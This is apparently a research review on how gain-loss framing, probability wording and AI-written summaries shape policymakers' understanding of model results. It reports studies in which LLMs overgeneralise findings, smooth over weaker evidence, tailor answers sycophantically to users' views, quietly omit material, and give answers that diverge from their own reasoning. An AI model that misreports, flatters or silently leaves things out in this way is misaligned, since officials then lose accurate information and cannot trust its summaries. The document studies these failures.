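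Some studies do find politicians a little more consistent than other people. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch MPs choices with real payoffs and hypothetical political decisions. The MPs departed from standard rational choice in the way prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. According to Vis and Stolwijk (2022), the MPs' attitudes to risk still depended on whether the text described gains or losses. They weighed probabilities more accurately than students did and exaggerated very small ones less. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found politicians more rational than students, though not fully rational. Practice may not explain the difference, because Vis and Stolwijk's own experiment with 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students found that political experience and expertise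 did not reduce biases.

Kertzer compared elites with the public across 162 experimental effects and found a significant difference in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, excluded 23 of these effects as unsuitable and found that only 28 of the remaining 139 experimental changes had clearly affected the public, and only 30 the elites. This is a good reason to doubt that the general comparison shows elites respond like everyone else, since two groups will also look alike when neither responds to a change. It matters less for the disease problem, where the wording had a large effect on both groups.

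The choices in all these experiments were hypothetical, so participants' answers had no real consequences. Most participants also answered alone, from a single short text, whereas a minister has officials and colleagues who may object. Banuri and colleagues tested discussion on a small scale by having 81 DfID economists answer alone and then in pairs. Discussion appeared to help with the table of results, although answering a second time may have helped too. It didn't reduce the framing gap, which was 17 points before discussion and slightly larger afterwards. But both members of each pair had read the same wording, so the experiment can't rule out that discussion might work better in a cabinet where one minister has read about lives saved and another about deaths.

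### Probability words, charts and stated uncertainty

The disease problem gives exact probabilities, whereas IPCC summaries often use calibrated language, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that American readers took such words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu and colleagues got the same result across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word. In the 2009 study, this worked better than giving them the IPCC's table of definitions.

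A misunderstanding of this size can change a decision. If a minister will pay for flood defences only when the chance of flooding is above 80%, a finding of "very likely", which means 90–100%, should be enough. A minister who takes the phrase to mean 70% will not pay. A writer who deletes "90–100%" to save space therefore removes information the minister needs, even though "very likely" is still accurate. The effect on decisions is an inference, because these experiments measured only what readers understood.

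Charts can also mislead people about uncertainty. American hurricane forecasts show a storm's probable path as a cone, which widens because forecasters are less sure where the centre will be several days ahead. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr reported in 2017 that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm itself would grow. People who saw a set of possible tracks made that mistake less often, but they expected more damage at a place if one of the tracks happened to cross it. Plotting a model ensemble as separate runs could mislead people in the same way, since the runs are only a sample of what could happen.

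In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference how much warming they expected by 2100, showed them a statistical summary of climate model results, and asked again. The policymakers gave the models less weight than their prior beliefs. Those who saw the individual model estimates as well as the range changed their minds more. Business students moved closer to the models than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them. The study is some of the most relevant evidence on model summaries because it tested people who use them. It also suggests that testing a format on students may give the wrong answer, even though students and officials respond similarly to the disease problem.

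Writers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2020) reports five experiments on whether this happens, with 5,780 people in total and topics such as unemployment and migration. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that the number was uncertain, while a numerical range reduced trust very little.

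These experiments are a good argument for keeping ranges in a summary, but they apply less directly to scenarios, because van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present or past facts, such as how many people were unemployed. Readers might react differently to a range for deaths next winter, which also depends on what the government does. The experiments also measured only whether people trusted the numbers, not whether they used them well.

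### Whether reading more removes the effect

Ministers usually have more than two sentences to read. If framing works only because the texts are so short, adding detail should remove the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand tested this by varying how much the chooser could read. They used four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble kept everything or nothing. Seven information cards gave further details of both options, such as costs, timing and the worst case.

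Six LLMs made 11,519 choices. Before each choice, the model could open either no cards or up to two, three or four. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the text described gains.

| LLM | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
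| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Adding two cards narrowed the gap in every LLM, though the prompt's format also changed, which may account for part of the drop. Adding more cards narrowed the gap further in four of the LLMs but widened it in the other two. GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without any cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had chosen 10 points as the level below which the gap would matter little, and they could be confident that it was below that level in only two of the 18 results with cards.

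Even where the gap narrowed, the cards may have pushed every choice towards safety rather than made the LLMs less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, and at the three- and four-card limits the LLMs opened the worst-case card at least 90% of the time. An LLM that leaned towards the gamble after reading about losses would then see several reasons to avoid it. Longer briefings can have the same effect if the extra pages mostly describe the drawbacks of one option.

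Much of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. That text closely resembles the disease problem, so the LLMs may have been repeating a pattern from their training data. They may instead have been reacting to the mention of deaths, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation was correct.

They also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards each time. When students opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The difference between gain and loss scenarios was −4 points when they opened two or three cards and 6 points when they opened all four. Neither difference is clearly distinct from zero, but the data also can't exclude gaps of more than 10 points.

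This result doesn't establish that reading more protects people, because the students chose how many cards to open, and those who read more may have been more careful anyway. Every student also saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains first, then the storm and the wildfire described as losses, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. The students opened fewer cards in the loss scenarios, perhaps because they were tired. A proper test would assign both the wording and the number of cards at random.

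For now, officials shouldn't rely on a longer briefing to offset the effect of a slanted opening sentence. The LLM results are also a limited guide to newer systems, because all six LLMs date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without a reasoning step. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found in 2026 that wording options as gains or losses made little difference to the choices reasoning LLMs made in their tests. But an LLM whose own choices are unaffected by wording can still write a one-sided sentence that could sway a minister. When officials use an LLM to recommend an option, Chandramouli and Gernand suggest testing that LLM and prompt with the question worded in more than one way.

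## Audits of what AI summaries change and leave out

Audits examine the text LLMs write, not the choices that LLMs or their readers make. Researchers pick source texts, have LLMs summarise them under fixed prompts, and code the summaries by marking particular changes according to agreed rules. Some also code human-written summaries of the same sources as a baseline.

### What the measures miss

The easiest way to compare a summary with its source is to have a program calculate a similarity score from shared words or related meanings. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows the weakness of these scores with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo wants pastries. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, a faithful summary scored 0.79.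 A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions still scored 0.72, and one that left out Ringo scored 0.71. A legitimate paraphrase scored lowest, at 0.62.

Auditors can instead split a summary into sentences and check whether the source supports each one. This catches invented facts but not omissions, so a summary of one supported sentence would get a perfect score. It also counts useful background from outside the source as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unfair to human writers, who deliberately add such background more often than AI models do.

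Human judges can notice omissions only if they know the source well, and fluent writing may mislead them. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), some specialists gave an "absence of errors and omissions" as a reason to suspect that AI had written a summary.

### Claims that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Two experts coded each text for three kinds of broad claim:

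- **Generics**, which describe a whole category instead of the people studied. One trial found that dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An LLM called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **Present-tense results.** Coffee that "did not result in" more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
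- **Recommendations.** Findings with "immediate implications for government communicators" became advice that those communicators "should consider" a more formal style.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the experts.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts contained one, which is also the increase in percentage points.

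| LLM | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Telling LLMs "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the overall odds that a summary would make a broad claim. The instruction had this kind of effect on most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with it, but not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that it may backfire in the same way as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

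Across three versions of Claude, the increase ranged from −1 to 20 points, and no version differed significantly from the abstracts. Claude may still overgeneralise, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20-point increase was close to the 21 points for ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the LLMs that overgeneralised. Neither increase would be significant under the stricter statistical threshold they set for this comparison.

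One audit compared LLM summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain significantly more broad claims than the original articles. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times those for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio may suggest. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, about 55 of 100 LLM summaries would have. The experts were also a demanding comparison, since a university press office might exaggerate more.

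Broadening a study's claims is arguably part of a summary's purpose. A doctor reads about a trial to learn how to treat future patients, and "the drug lowers blood sugar" is easier to use than a sentence about what happened to one sample. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad claims are justified but did not check which ones were. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's claims, because the original researchers may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence.

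This answer suits a minister's briefing, where the reader can't tell whether a claim came from the modellers or the LLM. But it means the results count departures from the source rather than errors. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts the same as dropping the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. The change that would matter most in policy, from describing a finding to recommending an action, affected at most 5% of summaries in the detailed results for the older LLMs. Those LLMs removed recommendations about as often as they added them.

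### Changes of tone and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, who also tested 18 remedies, measured whether a summary changes the tone of its source and whether it dwells on the source's opening. Four LLMs each summarised 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The two measures are:

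```
framing change   = (1/n) × Σ 1[ f_source ≠ f_summary ]
opening emphasis = (1/n) × Σ 1[ s_beginning > s_middle + 0.05 ]
```

Here n is the number of summaries, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each f is a positive, negative or neutral label assigned by another LLM, GPT-4o-mini. Each s is the similarity in meaning between the summary and one third of the source. Averaged over the four LLMs and both kinds of text, the label changed in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of summaries were noticeably closer in meaning to the beginning of the source than to its middle.

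The 21.86% figure is weak evidence that summaries change framing in ways that matter for decisions, because sentiment is a poor proxy for such framing. Most changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative never exceeded about 2% of an LLM's summaries. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which may only mean that the LLM described a customer's enthusiasm in neutral language. Labelling errors also inflate the figure. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 5% of texts at random, nearly 10% of pairs would appear to change even if every summary preserved the original sentiment.

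The measure of emphasis has a similar problem, since a news interview may well open with its main point. It also does not cover the end of the source, where a technical report may put its caveats.

### Whether newer LLMs do better

Developers have since replaced the LLMs in both audits, and nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on the LLMs of late 2026. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) provide the closest recent evidence in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if part of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker, narrower or more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

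To measure this, they extracted each report's main conclusions. One LLM searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for qualifications and contrary findings. A third LLM then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows the results for one of their four sets of research questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
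|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The audit also can't show whether the rates Peters and Chin-Yee found have fallen, because its task differs too much from summarising a single abstract. But overclaiming has clearly not disappeared. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, yet in this audit the Claude systems overstated about twice as many conclusions as the two OpenAI systems. A government that chooses an LLM because it did well in an audit would need to repeat the audit when the developer updates the model.

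Part of the problem was that the agents opened few of the pages they cited, 2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 19% for Luna. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the LLM to match its claims to the evidence, the share scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. So asking for accuracy doesn't always backfire, and an official who uploads the technical report may get a more careful summary than one who asks an agent to find it. Ministers often ask which of two approaches looks better, and smoothing was more pronounced for questions like that because the LLM dropped qualifications to justify its choice.

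Liu and colleagues found that people still write more faithful summaries than LLMs do. They compared human writers with five recent LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five kinds of source. Judges who did not know who wrote each summary preferred the human one to a given LLM's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They rated the human summaries higher for information and faithfulness, but found the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 summaries more coherent. A minister who judges a briefing by how well it reads could therefore prefer the less faithful one. Liu and colleagues also found that the LLMs kept closer to the order of the source and compressed it less.

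### Which findings and views survive

An LLM's summary of many documents can leave out whole findings even when every sentence in it is true. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates, written by five LLMs. They had another LLM reconstruct each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. If little of a speech could be reconstructed, the summary had neglected or distorted it.

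The summaries tended to represent speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small LLMs, Gemma3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Instructing the LLMs to give all speakers equal attention didn't help, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced the effect. Left-of-centre parties were represented better than others, mostly because the LLMs omitted more of what the other parties said rather than misstating it. If the same pattern holds for technical reports, a scenario in a middle chapter is more likely to be poorly represented than one in the first chapter.

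AI summaries capture minority views slightly less well than majority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which 18 LLMs summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing life. A program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. People who thought their view differed from most Americans' scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on AI. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups picked at random differed by 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

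These gaps are small, and the program's scores agreed only moderately with people's. One likely cause is that people who considered themselves in the minority often wrote tentatively, for instance that they were "not sure" and wanted more data, which may have made their opinions easier to overlook. A modelling group that states its results cautiously could likewise be overlooked in favour of a more confident one. A similarity score might not reveal this, because *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which summaries stayed close to their sources in meaning while suppressing minority views.

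There is less evidence about adverse results, such as a drug's side effects or a policy's costs. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the recorded results of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for selective reporting was 2.71, which Williams interprets as a tendency to present results favourably. But minor problems in about 15 of the 51 summaries, and none in the rest, would give the same average. Unsupported claims were much more common, averaging 1.55, even though the prompt told the LLMs to use only the trial record.

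To find out what an LLM leaves out when it summarizes a whole literature, someone has to read all of that literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) points out that three earlier studies checked whether an LLM's statements were true and its citations real, but did not ask experts to compare a synthesis with a complete manual review. So it compares LLM syntheses of 102 articles with such a review. Few governments could do a complete manual review for each briefing, but they might do one once to test an LLM they plan to use often.

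### Political slant

The most favourable results for AI summaries come from news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American articles, produced by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining sentences contained something the article did not confirm.

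The summaries were also less partisan than the articles. About 31% of articles with an ideological slant received more neutral summaries, while 95% of neutral articles received neutral ones. The browsers toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how journalists express praise and criticism rather than a bias in the LLMs.

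Other audits disagree about whether LLM summaries favour centrist views. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that news summaries by nine LLMs drifted towards centrist framing. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 LLMs on combining left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles about the same event, and found that the summaries gave centrist views too little space. Larger LLMs were not consistently fairer than medium-sized ones. Both results could be true, because an LLM may soften the wording of a single article but pick the most distinctive statements when summarising several.

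Neutral wording is less clearly desirable in a summary of model results. The browsers reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and fear in 21%, which is probably welcome in political news. But if an epidemic model projects that hospitals will overflow, a calmer summary may be less accurate.

### The reader, the named author, the language and the LLM's origin

LLMs often adapt their answers to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of it, including open agreement, leaving out caveats that the user would find uncomfortable, and matching the user's level of certainty. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that AI assistants systematically shift free-form answers towards users' stated views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier research which found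 that making LLMs larger and training them to follow instructions both increased sycophancy on subjective tasks, including political questions where the prompt identified the user as liberal or conservative.

An AI may tailor its explanations to a user's views even when the user hasn't stated them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that compared AI explanations of ten political topics, including climate change and trade, with and without the user's past conversations in the prompt. The users rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

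These studies all concern answers and explanations. An LLM summarising a fixed report has less room to please the reader, but it can still do so, most easily by leaving things out. Published tests of whether a summary shifts with the reader's opinion are hard to find.

The named author of a text can also affect how an LLM treats it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four LLMs how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on subjects such as pandemic policy and international relations. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. Agreement fell most in the Chinese LLM DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. One of its explanations was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position on Taiwan. Germani and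 Spitale tested ratings, not summaries, and these LLMs are now out of date. But an LLM that agrees less with a text because of its author's nationality might also give that text less space in a summary.

The same LLM can summarize the same source less accurately in one language than in another. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), an LLM correctly described a football match as a Scottish Cup semi-final in German, but called it the final in Hungarian and a "Champions Cup" semi-final in Turkish. The method of producing the translated summaries also mattered, since one method turned an allegation into a stated fact. In the European Parliament audit, Claude represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when it worked from official English translations. The translators may have already lost some of the content.

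LLMs from different countries leave out different things. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked LLMs about political figures and found that refusals and omissions mostly suited the developer's home audience. Omissions are harder to spot than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics outright, but that its answers on subjects such as Covid-19 and environmental protests often diverged from the reasoning it had generated just before. American LLMs can also omit material without clearly refusing. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that some LLMs replaced a requested text with a "neutral" summary, and that GPT-5 was the most likely to return a version with sections removed.

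### What an audit of model results would count

None of these audits focused on reports about climate, epidemic or economic models, although Peters and Chin-Yee's abstracts may include a few modelling papers. Williams's trial records come closest, because the LLMs had to turn recorded results into prose. Galiani and colleagues studied climate summaries, but people had written them.

The invented epidemic with three options shows how well the existing measures would apply to summaries of model results. Suppose an LLM summarises it as "Closures cut epidemic deaths by two thirds and should start early." Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would find a generic claim, a result stated in the present tense and a recommendation, but would count the summary as overgeneralised only once.

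However, their rule about tense works badly for model results. A trial reports what happened to particular patients, so the past tense limits the claim to them. Modellers describe what would happen under certain assumptions, and normally write "would" or use the present tense. Coders should check whether the summary keeps the condition, such as "if nobody changes their behaviour". Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths depended on that condition and was not a forecast.

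The three accurate one-sentence summaries of the closure table would pass most existing audits. The source supports each of them, their tone is neutral and none recommends anything. Counting what they include reveals more:

| Summary | Options | Median deaths | Ranges | Closure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure cuts deaths by two thirds | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Full instead of partial closure costs 2 million per further death averted | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
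| All three medians, with costs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The summary that gives all three medians looks best by this count, even though it omits the ranges and so makes doing nothing seem safe. Auditors would therefore also need to record which option each omission favours.

A single summary can't show whether an LLM favours an option or just ran out of space. This is easier to test with model output than with most sources, because auditors can generate hundreds of tables in which different options come out best and use a program to check which numbers the summaries include. If the omissions favour school closures whatever the table shows, the LLM is biased towards closures. Auditors could then add a line to the prompt, such as "the minister wants to keep schools open", and check which numbers the new summaries leave out.

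## Tests of how AI puts probability and confidence into words

Suppose two models each estimate a 30% chance of a major flood next winter, the first with a range of 27% to 33% and the second with a range of 5% to 60%. A minister who would buy temporary barriers only if the chance were above 50% can safely decline after the first forecast. After the second, it may be worth paying for better river data before deciding, because the new estimate could be above 50%. Describing the flood as "unlikely" in both cases is accurate but leaves out this difference.

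A summary has to convey both how likely an outcome is and how certain that estimate is. The IPCC expresses likelihood with terms such as "likely" and confidence with levels from "very low" to "very high". The confidence levels reflect the quality and amount of evidence and how much experts agree.

### A test with simulated forecasts

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether LLMs can choose suitable words for both. They simulated the forecasts, so they knew exactly what each one should convey. Each forecast came from a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Its peak, m, is the most plausible chance of the event. A second number, k, sets how tightly the curve clusters around the peak, as if the forecast rested on k earlier observations. In the usual notation for a Beta distribution:

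```
α = m(k − 2) + 1
β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1
```

Combining ten values of m, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten values of k, from 50 to 950, gave 100 forecasts. When m is 0.35, for example, 90% of the curve lies between about 25% and 47% if k is 50, and between about 32% and 38% if k is 950.

The researchers drew 100 values from each curve, listed them in a prompt, and told nine LLMs to pick one phrase for likelihood and one for uncertainty. The likelihood phrases were the IPCC's seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain". The seven uncertainty phrases ran from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The prompts presented the numbers as predictions about catastrophic floods, cancer, a severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at each of ten "temperatures",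 settings that control how randomly an LLM chooses words.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that match. If an LLM answers "likely" eight times and "very likely" twice, 29 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.64. The calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers:

```
calibration = (J / J_max) × log(g) / log(7)
```

J_max is the number of pairs of forecasts for which the LLM chose different phrases. J is the number of those pairs in which the LLM gave the stronger phrase to the forecast with the higher value (m for likelihood, k for uncertainty), with ties counting as half. g is the number of phrases the LLM used. An LLM that used all seven phrases in perfect order would score 1, and one that used all seven at random would score about 0.5.

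| LLM | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
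| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 expressed likelihood very well. It used a single phrase for each value of m, and its choices were close to the published meanings of those phrases. The setting barely affected its wording, so it described a flood and a restaurant booking in the same terms when the numbers were the same. The setting changed the smaller LLMs' scores, but not in a consistent direction. To express uncertainty, all nine LLMs mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the value of k.

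The uncertainty scores probably make the LLMs look worse than they are. At the same k, a forecast near 5% has a narrower spread than one near 50%, so an LLM that judged the spread correctly could still lose points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues rescored the answers by the actual spread, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. An LLM that uses only three phrases also can't score above 0.56 under the formula, however well it orders them. Using few phrases may have been reasonable, because even the vaguest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. That is much narrower than a range of 5% to 60%, so "completely uncertain" would not have described any of them well.

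The researchers suspected that the LLMs had trouble working out the peak and spread from 100 raw numbers, so they ran the test again with m and k stated in the prompt. No LLM improved, and several of the smaller ones did slightly worse. The LLMs therefore seem to have trouble turning a known number into a phrase. This is understandable for uncertainty, because no standard value of k counts as "highly certain", whereas the IPCC publishes a range for each likelihood term. Defining the phrases in the prompt or giving a range instead of k might help, but the study tested neither.

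Six of the nine LLMs have only four to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that an LLM learns in training. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial LLM, and OpenAI has since released several successors. The poor likelihood scores therefore mostly reflect the performance of small LLMs. They still matter to a government that runs a small LLM on its own computers to keep documents confidential.

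This test is closer than most to summarising model results, because the LLM starts from a model's numbers. Its results should apply best to probabilistic flood or epidemic forecasts, and less well to climate and economic scenarios, which often have no probabilities attached. Unlike in this test, an LLM writing a real summary can also choose its own words. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, proposes having LLMs write outlooks from a few summary values, but leaves this to future work.

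### What probability words mean to an LLM

An LLM can mean something different by a probability word than its readers do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 LLMs what probability each of 11 expressions stands for and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The LLMs ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave higher numbers for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among LLMs and 37% among people. An LLM that writes "possible" for an even chance may therefore lead readers to underestimate it, adding to the errors people already make when they interpret each other's probability words.

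Petridis and colleagues also had each LLM turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how LLMs use phrases like "very likely" about their own answers. They fitted a number to each phrase according to how well it predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. "Very likely" was fitted at 0.36, although people take it to mean about 0.85. "Likely" was fitted at zero, which suggests that some of these numbers rest on very few answers. The result is a reason for caution when asking an LLM for its own forecast. It applies less to summaries, where the probability comes from a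 quantitative model and the LLM only has to report it.

LLMs may also explain probabilities less often when the stakes are high. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) found this effect when a medical scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens when an official writes to an LLM in a crisis.

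### Judging the IPCC's confidence levels

ClimateX is a set of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each ending with a confidence level in brackets. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the level from 300 of them and asked LLMs to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 48.7% correct. Random guessing would get 25%, and three educated people without climate expertise got 36.2%. Nearly all the LLMs tended to choose too high a level, particularly for findings that the IPCC had rated low or medium.

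More reasoning did not reliably make Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate. It got 41.7% right without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a moderate amount and 41.7% with the maximum. With only 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the early gain could be chance. The model's overconfidence also grew from 6% to 21% as reasoning increased within the lower part of the range tested.

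Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the search found the IPCC's own sentences, with their confidence levels attached. Either explanation is another reason to give an LLM the report itself.

The 48.7% figure is a poor guide to how often an LLM would get a confidence level wrong when summarising an IPCC report, because it would only need to copy the level from the text. The figure is more relevant to an official who asks a chatbot about climate change without attaching a report. It may overstate how well LLMs would do with epidemic and economic models, since IPCC findings are widely available online and LLMs have probably seen many of them in training, whereas a new modelling report would be unfamiliar.

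### Whether "possible" survives

Doctors' notes often contain hedges that affect treatment. "Possible pneumonia" may require another scan, while "pneumonia" requires antibiotics. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "likely", "possible" or "cannot exclude" qualified a medical finding. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b then summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients.

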